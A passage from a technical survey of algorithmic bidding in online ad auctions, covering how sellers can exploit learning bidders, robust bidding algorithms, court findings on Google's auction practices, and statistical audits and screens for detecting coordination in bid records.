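Raising the floor from 80% to 85% cut the transformer method's score from 43.9 to 25.8, while BidFlow's fell only from 36.0 to 32.0. This suggests that the transformer method depended on cheap impressions, but not that it coordinated with other bidders to get them. When the floor rose to 90%, the average score across all advertisers rose slightly with the transformer method, from 20.1 to 20.3, and fell with BidFlow, from 24.4 to 20.7. Yang and colleagues nevertheless claim that the average fell faster with the transformer method.

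They also cite MAAB as evidence that agents with similar designs learn to bid low together. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the competing and cooperating agents had the same design and different rewards, so similar design alone can't explain the low bids.

### Protection or overcharging

A platform that corrects low bids also profits if it raises them too far, and it controls most of what an advertiser would need to check. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* points out that platforms supply the autobidders, predict the values they use and design the auction rules. In Kuaishou's live test of BidFlow, the researchers counted a 0.30% rise in advertisers' spending as an improvement. The extra spending may have bought more conversions, but spending would also rise if the platform charged more.

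Suppose an impression is worth $10 to A and $8 to B in a second-price auction, and both want profit. If they compete, A wins and pays $8. If their agents have learned to keep the price at $3, a minimum bid that raises B's agent's bid to $8 restores the competitive price. If the minimum raises that bid to $9.50, A pays $1.50 too much. B loses either way and pays nothing, so it has no reason to complain. A sees only that its price has gone up, and would need to know B's value to tell the two cases apart. If B has a return target, knowing its value may not be enough, because B's agent may then have good reason to bid above $8.

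An advertiser could run part of its campaign with its own bidding software and compare the cost per sale. This might show that the platform's agent overpays, but it would not reveal inflated bids from rivals' agents, because both parts of the campaign would face them. Mou and colleagues measure how much an advertiser could gain by changing only its own multiplier. This measure has the same limitation, because an agent can respond as well as possible to prices that are too high. An advertiser that sees the minimum bid needed to win learns what it had to beat, but not whether that bid served the rival's interests.

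An auditor with the platform's records could use the losing bids to check whether each advertiser would still have met its budget and return target if its autobidder had won more often at the prices it bid. If winning with many of these bids would have exceeded the budget or missed the target, the software has probably been raising prices for other advertisers. The auditor would need the training objectives too, since a minimum bid used only in training doesn't appear in the auction records as a reserve price. They would also have to check the platform's value predictions, because inflated predictions could make excessive bids look justified.

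Publishing the rules helps only if the platform follows them, and the allegation reported in PPC Land's *Amazon charged advertisers their full bid 79% of the time, FTC says* gives advertisers some reason to doubt that it will. This distrust can also hurt the platform. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a model by Perlroth and Mehta in which the platform can change reserve prices after seeing the bids. Profit-seeking advertisers then prefer to give their autobidder an average target rather than the most they would pay for one more sale. If the platform stopped offering average targets, advertisers would understate that maximum so much that the platform's revenue would fall.

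## How a seller or a platform can exploit learning bidders

A seller can profit from bidding software it didn't supply. If the software chooses bids by their average past results, the seller can arrange the auctions so that those averages are a poor guide to the next bid. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, prove that a seller facing this kind of bidder, called a mean-based learner, can take almost everything the impressions are worth to the bidder.

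### Free impressions first, high prices later

Their example, scaled here to 1,200 auctions, has one seller and one advertiser. An impression is worth $2.50 to the advertiser in half of the auctions, $5 in a quarter and $10 in a quarter, for an average of $5. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most an average of $2.50 per auction, or $3,000 in total. It can earn this by charging $2.50 and always selling, charging $5 and selling half the time, or charging $10 and selling a quarter of the time.

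The advertiser's software runs a separate learner for each value. The seller accepts only bids of zero, which never win, and bids of $10, which always win. The winner pays nothing in the first 600 auctions and $10 in each of the last 600.

- The $10 learner profits at first and breaks even later, so it always bids $10.
- The $5 learner gains $5 an auction in the first half and loses $5 an auction in the second. Its average profit from bidding $10 reaches zero only at the very end, so it keeps buying.
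- The $2.50 learner gains $2.50 an auction and then loses $7.50. Its average reaches zero after 200 paid auctions, and it stops buying at auction 800.

From auction 601 to 800, the advertiser always pays $10, for $2,000 in total. In the last 400 auctions, it pays $10 half the time, for another $2,000. The seller earns $4,000, a third more than with the best fixed price. The $5 learner ends with no profit, but it has no regret either, because bidding zero every time would also have earned nothing.

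The seller can get close to the full $6,000 that the impressions are worth by offering more possible bids, each with a cheap period followed by an expensive one. It can fix the schedule in advance, and the same schedule works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. The seller doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithm the buyers use.

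This auction looks nothing like a real one, and it works only if the software will bid more than an impression is worth. Software designed to maximize profit has no reason to do that in a first-price or generalized second-price auction. Braverman and colleagues therefore also study learners that never bid above value, and show that the seller's best plan against them is a first-price auction with a falling reserve price. In the example, the reserve is $5 for the first 400 auctions and $2.50 for the other 800.

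| Value of the impression | What the learner does | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Bids $2.50, which wins only in the last 800 auctions | $1,000 |
| $5 | Bids $5, then switches to $2.50 when the reserve falls | $1,000 |
| $10 | Bids $5 throughout | $1,500 |

The $10 learner overpays because, in the first 400 auctions, a bid of $5 earned it $5 each time and a bid of $2.50 earned nothing. After the reserve falls, the lower bid earns $2.50 more per auction, but its total takes all 800 remaining auctions to catch up. The seller earns $3,500, which is less than with the first schedule but $500 more than with a fixed price. For some distributions of values, a falling reserve earns many times as much as the best fixed price.

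Braverman and colleagues point out that bidding software in the middle of an expensive period can't determine whether prices have changed for good, so an advertiser that is overpaying may not know to stop. They also note that an advertiser can face this problem without any rivals. A company that is the only bidder on its own name still has to meet the search engine's reserve price, and search engines generally don't publish how they set it. They cite only anecdotal evidence that these reserves change over time.

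### Which learners resist

The $5 learner in the first example would have done better by copying the $2.50 learner and stopping at auction 800. It would have gained $750 from free impressions and lost $250 on expensive ones, for a net gain of $500. Braverman and colleagues build an algorithm that makes this comparison. For each value, it has low regret relative to every fixed bid and to the way it bids when its value is lower.

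This protects the advertiser because the algorithm wouldn't gain by acting as if its value were lower. Its chances of winning and its payments over the whole series therefore satisfy the same conditions as in a truthful auction. No truthful auction with a single buyer earns more than the best fixed price, so the seller can't earn more than that here.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask the same question about games in general. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by announcing its strategy in advance and letting the other player make its best reply. Under mild assumptions, a player facing any no-regret learner can earn almost this value per round. The player can't earn more than the Stackelberg value if the learner has vanishing swap regret or only two actions, but sometimes can against a mean-based learner with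 three actions.

In their example, a player chooses Top or Bottom and a learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player would like to combine Bottom with Right, but a learner that expected Bottom would choose Middle. The Stackelberg value is zero. The player can do better by choosing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, while the total payoff it records for Middle falls by 1 every round. After the switch, Left soon loses its small lead over Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total takes the whole second half to recover, so the learner chooses Right. The player earns 2 a round in the second half and averages 1 overall. A learner with low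 swap regret would not have kept choosing Right, because Middle had a higher payoff in those rounds.

In a first-price auction where values stay the same, low swap regret therefore stops the seller from exploiting the bidders and protects the seller by bringing bids to the competitive price. Hartline notes that when values change from one auction to the next, bidders need a more sophisticated version of swap regret to resist manipulation. Mean-based learning helps the seller because it rules out stable low bids and leaves the bidder open to exploitation.

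A rival bidder can also exploit a learner. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) cites a 2024 result showing similar manipulation between two bidders in first-price auctions, and a 2025 proof that computing a near-optimal plan against multiplicative weights is NP-hard in general games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) derives a hardness result for mean-based learners from the independent set problem, a standard hard problem about networks. These results give advertisers little protection, because a seller doesn't need the best possible plan to exploit them, and in the example above a single cut in the reserve price was enough.

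### Bidding software built to withstand the seller

Braverman and colleagues' robust algorithm is complicated and learns slowly. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) shows that gradient ascent, a common method that adjusts a strategy in small steps towards higher profit, gives the same protection. The regret of gradient ascent over T auctions grows in proportion to √T, compared with T^(7/8) for the earlier algorithm.

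The simpler of the two algorithms keeps a threshold for each possible bid, and bids at least that amount when an impression's value exceeds the threshold. After each auction, it receives the minimum bid that would have won. It raises the thresholds for all higher bids by a small fixed step, because bidding that much would have meant overpaying. It lowers the threshold for the minimum winning bid so that it makes that bid for more impressions.

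Suppose the chance that an impression is worth more than x dollars is 1/x, for x between 1 and almost 8. Any fixed price in that range earns the seller $1 an auction on average. Bidders can bid $0, $1 or $2, and the seller sets a reserve of $2 for the first half of the auctions and $1 for the second. For an impression worth $6, a mean-based learner bids $2 throughout. In the first half, bidding $2 earns it $4 an auction and bidding $1 earns nothing. In the second half, bidding $1 earns only $1 an auction more than bidding $2, which is too little to overtake the earlier lead. Kumar and colleagues calculate that the seller earns at least 12.5% more than with a fixed price. Their own bidding algorithm switches to $1 soon after the reserve falls, so the seller gains almost nothing over a fixed price.

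The program adapts quickly because it keeps each bid's threshold from falling below the bid itself. Once the threshold for bidding $2 reaches $2, further auctions at the high reserve don't change it, so the program has little to unlearn. A closely related algorithm keeps adding up past results and applies such limits only when it bids, which makes it mean-based, and a seller can exploit it.

The proof shows where any extra revenue has to come from. Let b be the minimum winning bid, ε the step between bids, p the probability that the program bids at least b, and q the sum of its probabilities of bidding at least each higher amount. The seller expects to receive b·p + ε·q. Let v(p) be the value that the advertiser's impressions exceed with probability p. Gradient ascent then raises p at the rate v(p) − b and lowers each of the higher probabilities at the rate ε. If Φ is half the sum of the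 squares of all these probabilities,

revenue + change in Φ = (b·p + ε·q) + p·(v(p) − b) − ε·q = p·v(p).

The right-hand side is what the seller would earn by charging a fixed price of v(p), so it can't exceed the revenue from the best fixed price. Anything the seller earns beyond that lowers Φ, which has a limited range. The total excess therefore stays below a constant in this smoothed version, and grows at most in proportion to √T for a program that moves in separate steps.

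Advertisers also gain almost nothing by entering false values into the simpler algorithm. With a mean-based autobidder in the same example, however, an advertiser whose true value is above $4 would do better to report about $2, because the autobidder switches to the lower bid in time if it is given a value of $2.

Zhao shows that robustness depends on what the program learns about, rather than on gradient ascent. The usual approach trains a separate learner for each value. Zhao's program instead learns what share of its impressions should get each bid, with higher bids going to more valuable impressions. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20% for bids of $0, $1 and $2, it bids nothing for the least valuable half and $2 for the most valuable fifth. Any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, becomes robust when it learns this way. The guarantee covers several bidders and holds even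 if the seller changes the auction format every round, provided a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

Both guarantees apply to bidders that maximise profit. They cap the seller's revenue at what the best single auction would earn, and that auction may include a high reserve price. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm also needs an accurate report of the minimum winning bid, so its guarantee doesn't cover the invented competing bids in *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer*.

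### When past bids set the reserve price

A seller can also learn, by using an advertiser's past bids to set the reserve price that advertiser will face in future auctions. In a second-price auction, an advertiser does best by bidding its true value, provided the reserve doesn't depend on its own bids. If today's bid affects tomorrow's reserve, a truthful bid gives the seller information it can use to charge the advertiser more later.

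Suppose an advertiser is the only bidder, and its values are spread evenly between $0 and $10. If it bids its true values, the seller learns the distribution and sets the most profitable reserve, $5. The advertiser wins half the auctions, with an average profit of $1.25 per auction. If it always bid half its value instead, the seller would see bids between $0 and $5 and set a reserve of $2.50. The advertiser would win the same impressions at half the price, and its average profit would double to $2.50.

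Abeille, Calauzenes and El Karoui (2018), in *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions*, show that buyers who understand how the seller sets the reserve have a reason to bid below value in auctions meant to be truthful, including a VCG auction with the most profitable reserve. In one such auction, they find an equilibrium in which buyers earn what they would in a first-price auction with no reserve. They recommend going back to that simpler format, or at least using reserves that are the same for everyone and don't change with the bids. All three work at Criteo, an advertising company that buys ad space and would benefit from lower reserves.

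A seller can weaken the incentive by setting each bidder's reserve from other bidders' bids, but this doesn't help with only one bidder. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) sets a standard for judging such rules. With high probability, bidding truthfully should cost an advertiser no more than a small amount, on average, in each later auction it enters.

Simple learning software reacts to the prices it has already faced and doesn't plan its bids to influence later reserve prices, so it may reveal the advertiser's value where a more strategic bidder would hide it. An advertiser that does hide its value will appear to be suppressing its bids, even though it isn't coordinating with anyone.

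### Advertisers with return targets

Return targets also allow manipulation. In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang simulate second-price auctions with five advertisers and ten items. When one advertiser cuts its target cost per action to 95% of the original, it wins more, even though a lower target should win it less.

In response to the cut, the advertiser's autobidder lowers its bids, including its bid for an item it shares with a second advertiser. The second can't afford the whole item, so it bids less too, and a third advertiser follows. A fourth now pays lower prices and uses the savings to bid more, which makes other items more expensive for the second and third. To stay within its target, the second gives up part of the shared item, and the first advertiser gets that part. Li and Tang say that such cases are infrequent but not hard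 to find in real or artificial data.

The seller can also manipulate these markets. If each advertiser needs at least $1 of value for every dollar it spends, total revenue can't exceed the total value the advertisers receive. A seller that can predict values accurately can approach this limit by adding a bonus to the bids of advertisers it expects to have high values and setting reserves close to those values. Advertisers with lower values then have to bid more to win anything, which raises prices. Each auction remains truthful on its own. An advertiser that pays full value still gets $1 of value per dollar, so high revenue doesn't prove that the platform has broken the advertiser's instructions.

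One part of a platform can also gain at another's expense. Li and Tang used data from two of a platform's ad networks, covering 59,330 bidders and 222,791 items, to simulate reserve prices on only one. Revenue on that network rose, but autobidders that had to meet a single target across both networks spent less on the other. Beyond a certain point, the first network's extra revenue came entirely from the second, though a team judged only on the first network's revenue would still have counted the reserve prices as a success.

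### What courts have found about Google's auctions

Court records show that a platform can change auction rules and bids in ways that outsiders don't see, but give less evidence that a platform has deliberately exploited learning software.

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google liable for monopolising two markets, as Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) explains. One was the market for exchanges that sell display ads on the open web, and the other was the market for the ad servers that publishers use. The ruling covers several auction practices:

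- First Look gave AdX, Google's exchange, the chance to buy an impression before rival exchanges could compete for it.
- Last Look came after publishers had adopted header bidding. AdX could see the best header bid before selling the impression. If that bid was $3, a buyer on AdX could win by paying slightly more.
- Sell-side dynamic revenue share changed Google's commission from one impression to the next. If an AdX buyer paid $3.50 and Google kept 20%, the publisher would get $2.80 and prefer the $3 header bid. By cutting its commission to 14%, Google could offer the publisher $3.01 and win.
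- Unified Pricing Rules, introduced in 2019, stopped publishers from setting a higher price floor for AdX than for other exchanges.

A Justice Department brief quotes the judge's findings that Last Look "entrenched Google's monopoly power" and disadvantaged publishers, that the changing commission "compounded" this harm, and that Google used "coercive monopoly power" to impose the pricing rules. These findings concern harm to publishers and rival exchanges. Last Look could even reduce what AdX buyers paid, because they only had to beat a bid already known to AdX.

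Google vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland told reporters that the company had won half of the case and would appeal the other half (The Washington Times, 2025). The judge had rejected the government's claim about a separate market for advertiser ad networks. In a longer version of the statement, published by The Current, Google said that publishers have many options and choose its tools because they are simple and affordable. The judge later let Google keep AdX but required changes to how it operates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge allows Google to avoid breakup in win against DOJ*.

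PubMatic (2025), a rival exchange, alleges in its own lawsuit that Google's Project Poirot secretly reduced the bids that DV360, Google's demand-side platform, placed on competing exchanges. PPC Land dates the project to 2017. If so, those exchanges would have seen many advertisers' bids fall together, as if the advertisers had coordinated, when the cause was a change in one company's software. The lower bids could also have been ordinary bid shading on any exchange that had moved to the first-price rule.

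Texas and other states made a different allegation about Project Bernanke in a 2020 lawsuit. Google's buying tool for smaller advertisers normally sent its two highest bids to AdX. Suppose these were $10 and $8, and the best outside bid was $5. Ignoring commissions, the winner would pay $8 and the publisher would receive all of it. According to the states, Google sometimes held back the second bid, so the publisher received only $5 while the advertiser still paid $8. Google allegedly put the $3 difference into a pool and used it to raise its advertisers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost. An agency can similarly hold back one client's bid to help another, but here the agent allegedly controlled the savings. Google acknowledged that the project existed but denied that using its own data to inform bids was improper.

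The same lawsuit alleges that Google's reserve price optimisation used advertisers' past bids to set individual reserves. Advertisers who believed they were in an ordinary second-price auction would have had no reason to hide their values. If the allegation is true, this is the problem that Abeille and colleagues describe.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads, a ruling described in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Mehta found that Google had raised text ad prices by adjusting its auction, without considering what rivals charged, and treated this as evidence of monopoly power. One adjustment improved the runner-up's score, so the winner had to pay more to stay ahead. Another sometimes swapped the top two ads when their scores were close, which gave advertisers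 a reason to bid higher. Google argued that higher prices reflected more valuable ads. The ruling establishes that a platform can raise prices through its auction rules, but it doesn't address whether advertisers' software had been holding prices down beforehand.

### The same price rise with different causes

Suppose two advertisers have been paying $2 an impression, and the platform sets a reserve price of $8. If each values an impression at $10 and their software has learned to bid low, the reserve recovers most of the revenue the seller was losing. If one values it at $10 and the other at $2, then $2 was already the competitive price in a second-price auction, and the platform is taking another $6 per impression from the first advertiser.

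Tight budgets are a third possibility. Suppose 100 impressions are for sale and both bidders value each one at $10, but each bidder has only $100 to spend. Their combined budgets buy all 100 impressions at $2 each. With an $8 reserve, the seller still collects $200 but sells only 25 impressions. In all three cases, the price rises from $2 to $8.

Prices over time can be just as misleading. In Braverman and colleagues' first example, the advertiser pays nothing for 600 auctions and then $10. Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that the seller had detected and corrected bid suppression, when the free impressions were part of the seller's plan to overcharge. A platform can also cause bid suppression by trying to correct it. If it raises reserves whenever it learns that advertisers will pay more, they have a reason to bid lower, and the platform may then raise reserves again in response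 to their low bids.

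## Detecting coordination in bid records

Someone investigating low prices usually starts with an exchange's records, which list the bids, the winner and the price in each auction. They don't show what an impression was worth to each advertiser, the advertisers' budgets and return targets, or how their software chose bids. A platform that supplies the bidding software holds most of this information, but a publisher or a regulator has to ask for it.

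### Ten tied auctions

Suppose two rivals each bid 0.30 in ten first-price auctions, and each wins five. A bidder that values each ad slot at 1 earns 5 × 0.70 = 3.5. If it had bid 0.31 throughout, it would have won all ten and earned 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. A bidder that was competing and had learned the market would not keep giving up so much profit.

If the bidder had a budget of 1.5 and spent all of it on its five wins, it could have afforded only four impressions at 0.31 each, earning 2.76. The apparent regret then disappears, as it does for the two paced advertisers who each bid 40% of what an impression is worth. The regret would reappear if the bidder had at least 1.86 to spend, enough to win six auctions at 0.31 and earn 4.14. A return target can also explain the low bid. An advertiser that needs $3.30 of value for every dollar it spends can't pay an average of more than about 0.303 per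 impression.

The value v that the bidder places on an impression matters just as much. The bidder earned 5(v − 0.30) and could have earned 10(v − 0.31), which is more only if v is above 0.32. The same ten bids therefore look competitive if v is 0.32 but suspicious if v is 1.

### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) turns this kind of comparison into an audit of sellers' pricing software. It counts a seller as non-collusive if the seller's prices are close to the best reply to the market it faces, whatever its rivals do. The measure is calibrated regret, also called swap regret. Because the regulator may not know the seller's cost, the seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in a plausible range.

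External regret, the weaker measure, can miss high prices. In the paper's example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two goods are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller has no external regret, because with a single price it could no longer charge the two groups different prices. It has calibrated regret, because it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charges 0.66.

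Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that external regret can fail to detect coordination even when neither seller has such information. One seller can steer a mean-based learner into high prices that benefit both, and neither has external regret. This can't happen if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret.

To measure regret, the auditor must know what other prices would have earned, but sales data cover only the price charged. The software therefore has to log the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the resulting sales. The auditor then divides the sales by the probability of the price drawn, much as Exp3 does with its profits. The resulting estimates are right on average but noisy for prices the software rarely charges.

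The 2024 audit works only if the software charges every possible price with some minimum probability. A seller can meet this condition by adding occasional random prices to an existing algorithm. The 2025 version drops the condition and instead fills gaps in the data with the assumption least favorable to the seller. If a seller never charged 0.40, the auditor assumes that sales at 0.40 would have equaled sales at the next lower price the seller did try. That is the most the seller could have sold at 0.40 if demand falls as prices rise.

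The audit needs a very long record. The 2025 paper proves that this many rounds are enough:

T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·P/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, r the regret threshold and π the smallest probability the software assigns to any price it uses. A seller passes with probability at least 1 − α if its regret under the worst-case assumption is at most r at its true cost. It fails, also with probability at least 1 − α, if that regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost.

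With ten prices up to $1, a threshold of 5 cents, an error rate of 5% and a π of 1%, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. If the software never uses a price with a probability below 10%, the number falls to about 80 million. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice because the formula gives an upper bound. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

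### When a wrong cost looks right

The 2025 paper also tests the audit on Q-learners with Banchio and Skrzypacz's basic design. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 competed for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. Prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium.

The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, while one who thought 0.3 was plausible would pass it. The seller need not have entered a false cost in its software, because the programs arrived at prices that would have been competitive for a firm with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating the market to narrow the range of costs, and suggest that regulators could require outside software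 suppliers to log the costs their customers enter.

In a first-price auction, the bid replaces the price and the bidder's value replaces the cost. Accepting too low a value, such as 0.32 in the tied auctions, then misleads an auditor. For a bid the software never tried, the worst-case estimate comes from the next higher bid it did try, because higher bids win more often.

Unlike an auditor of sellers, an auditor with the exchange's records can tell from the rivals' bids what any other bid would have won, so the software doesn't have to bid at random to produce evidence. Values are harder to handle, because Hartline and colleagues assume that a seller's cost stays the same, whereas each impression has its own value. The auditor could use the value predictions in the autobidder's logs, if they are reliable. In second-price auctions, bidders can also pass the audit at very low prices, because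 such prices can leave neither bidder with any regret.

Failing the audit doesn't prove coordination, because software that optimises badly would also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this, but argue that a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use such software. Nekipelov and co-authors' estimates from Bing suggest that such failures could be common, since a strict threshold would have flagged many of the listings they studied.

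### Finding an agency's low bids

In generalized second-price auctions, many low bids are already best replies, so regret says little about whether an agency is coordinating its clients. Decarolis and colleagues compare the values implied by neighbouring bids instead. If an advertiser follows the competitive rule from the agency model, its value per click can be worked out as

implied value = (x′·b − x·p) / (x′ − x),

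where b is its bid, p is the price it pays, and x and x′ are the clicks in its own slot and in the slot above. The researchers' J-statistic is the implied value of the agency's lower-ranked client minus that of the advertiser just below it.

In the five-advertiser auction used earlier, one agency bids for the advertisers who value a click at $5 and $3. The advertiser below the $3 client has an implied value of $2.

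| How the agency bids | $3 client's bid | Client's implied value | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitively | $2.30 | $3.00 | 1.00 |
| As if the client's value were $2 | $1.80 | $2.00 | 0 |
| Without disguise | $1.60 | $1.60 | −0.40 |

A J of zero in one auction proves little, because a click might be worth only about $2 to the client. The researchers therefore use changes in quality scores, the multipliers a search engine applies to bids to favour ads that people are more likely to click. These scores change almost in real time, while the value of a click to an advertiser changes more slowly. Under competition, J varies with the scores but mostly stays above zero. An agency using the disguised strategy keeps adjusting its client's bid so that J returns to zero.

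In 100,000 simulated auctions, the three kinds of bidding were easy to tell apart when bidders knew the quality scores exactly. When their beliefs about the scores were off by about 5%, which earlier research on search auctions found to be typical, the results overlapped but still centred on different values. Errors of about 10% made detection harder.

The researchers then applied the method to their 71 keywords, using auctions from 12 days, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each keyword's median J. The interval was above zero for 32 keywords, which they classified as competitive. It was below zero for three, a sign of undisguised coordination. It included zero for the other 36, which they took as a sign of the disguised strategy.

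This last rule is the method's weak point. An interval can also include zero because the data are noisy or because two competing advertisers have nearly the same value. The calculation also doesn't account for similarities between successive auctions, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. Wider intervals would include zero more often, so the rule would report more coordination when the evidence was weaker.

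A tight budget can produce the same result. If the $3 client's software stretches the budget by bidding as though a click were worth $2, J is again about zero. Decarolis and colleagues don't model budgets. They cite another study of search auctions as evidence that budgets were not a major concern, but the bids in both studies predate today's autobidders.

As a check, they calculated J for Yahoo auctions from early 2008, when agencies seldom bid. The median was about 0.07, clearly above zero and significantly different from the median for the 71 keywords combined. Using the Yahoo result instead of zero as the cutoff raised the share of keywords classified as coordinated from 55% to 70%. The comparison supports the view that bidding in the main sample was unusual, but the datasets are nearly three years apart and may differ in more than the use of agencies.

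### Screens from procurement auctions

In procurement auctions, firms compete to sell to the government and the lowest bid wins. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found that auctions in Japan tended to have few losing bids just above the winning bid. The winner could have asked for slightly more and still won, so a competitive firm would have raised its price.

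The screen turns this observation into a limit on how many bids could have been competitive. Suppose firms' bids won a share D of the time, and would have won a share D′ if each had been higher by a fraction ρ. The *Supplement to "Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions"* (2022) shows that, in a very long record, the competitive share is at most

1 − [(1 + ρ)·D′ − D] / ρ.

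If firms won 25% of the time and would still have won 24.9% of the time with prices 1% higher, at least about 15% of their bids were noncompetitive, even if they had no costs. Positive costs would make the higher price more attractive.

Q-learners that tie in a first-price ad auction show a different pattern, because any one of them would win far more often by bidding slightly more. The equivalent in procurement is a small price cut, and Chassang and colleagues need an assumption about the firm's minimum profit margin to analyze that case.

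The same reasoning applies to a long series of ties at 0.30. Suppose the investigator is sure that each impression was worth at least 0.36. At that value, a bid of 0.31 wins for certain and earns 0.05, while a bid of 0.30 earns 0.06 if it wins. The lower bid makes sense only if the bidder expects to win with it at least five times in six, but it won half the time. If the bidder's expectations were right on average, it could have bid competitively in at most 60% of the auctions. If the investigator can't rule out a value of 0.32, the limit rises to 100% and the screen provides no evidence of coordination.

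*Data Driven Regulation*, an earlier paper by Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, uses the term "safe tests" for tests that competitive bidders always pass, although some noncompetitive bidders may pass too. In ad auctions, such a test is safe only if it allows for the bidders' actual goals and limits. The tied bidder with a budget of 1.5 was competing but would fail a test that ignored its budget. Learning software could also fail if its expectations stayed wrong for a long time.

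A related screen uses the pattern of wins. Cartels often take turns winning contracts, but firms may also alternate because a firm that is busy with one contract has higher costs for the next. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) separates these explanations by comparing firms that won or lost by a small difference in bids. If costs explain the pattern, the narrow winners and narrow losers should have similar records of recent wins.

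In ad auctions, budget pacing can produce the same pattern of wins as a bid-rotation scheme. When two identical advertisers pace their budgets, each bids less after a win and more after a loss, so they take turns winning once their bids are close. Comparing the winners and losers of near ties by who won the time before can therefore be misleading.

### Tests on the software itself

An investigator who can run copies of the software can change one program's behaviour and see how the others respond. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) does this in a simulated power market. Four generators sell electricity across a small grid, and neural networks learn to set their bids over 100,000 market rounds. Each network receives its own output and profit and the price at every point on the grid, but not its rivals' bids.

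The researchers trained the networks in 18 versions of the market and selected three for further testing. In these three, prices were above the competitive level, bids were fairly stable, and at least one generator could have earned more in the short run by changing its bid. They then ran three tests:

- They forced one generator to make its most profitable bid against its rivals' latest bids. In both low-demand markets, rivals cut their bids and the generator's profit fell, then bids and profits recovered. In the third market, which had medium demand, the rivals showed no such response and the generator kept its gain.
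- They retrained the networks with very little memory and very little concern for future profits. The apparent punishment disappeared from the low-demand markets, but bids did not consistently fall.
- They made the generators take turns choosing their best replies. In the low-demand markets, the first changes raised profits, but further rounds generally left the generators worse off than before. The medium-demand market did not show this pattern.

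Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that the third market reflects market power created by the grid. When a power line is full, a generator on the far side of it faces less competition and can charge more. The second test suggests that such market power also explains part of the high prices in the other two markets, since bids stayed high after the punishment was gone. In an ad auction, a tight budget or a weak rival can similarly keep the price low without any coordination.

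The apparent punishment needs a further check because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Calvano's pricing programs reacted the same way to a forced price increase, which no cartel would punish. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou report no such test. The retraining shows that the reaction depends on memory or the weight given to future rewards, but it does not show that the prospect of that reaction keeps the generators from changing their bids.

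An investigator running a deviation test can also mistake searching for punishment. If one of Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners were forced to bid higher, its rival's search for a new bid could look like a short price war followed by forgiveness, even though these programs can't punish anyone. Investigators should therefore check what the software keeps in memory before interpreting its response.

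Hartline and colleagues prefer auditing data from pricing software's actual use to testing the software in a laboratory. They argue that the software responds to so many inputs that an investigator can try only a small fraction of them, and that it may behave differently under examination, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Auditing data from actual use avoids both problems but makes the cause of a low bid harder to identify.

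### Bids that move together

Tests of a single bidder's record miss coordination that appears only in the correlation between bidders' bids. Pairwise tests compare two bidders by measuring whether their bids are high and low at the same times, or whether changes in one bidder's bids accompany changes in the other's. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou calculated both kinds of correlation when screening their 18 markets, but based their conclusions on the behavioural tests.

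Bids often move together even when bidders are competing. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all raise their prices during the week because demand is higher. They argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid this kind of correlation. Advertisers also respond to shared demand, and two that use the same click predictions will raise their bids for the same readers.

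Suppose two advertisers each bid half of their estimated value. Each estimate combines a prediction they share with the advertiser's private information. If the shared prediction has four times the variance of the private information, their bids have a correlation of 0.8, although neither advertiser reacts to the other. An investigator can try to remove the shared part by comparing auctions at the same hour, for the same kind of device and reader. If these controls explain three-quarters of the variance in the shared prediction, a correlation of 0.5 remains.

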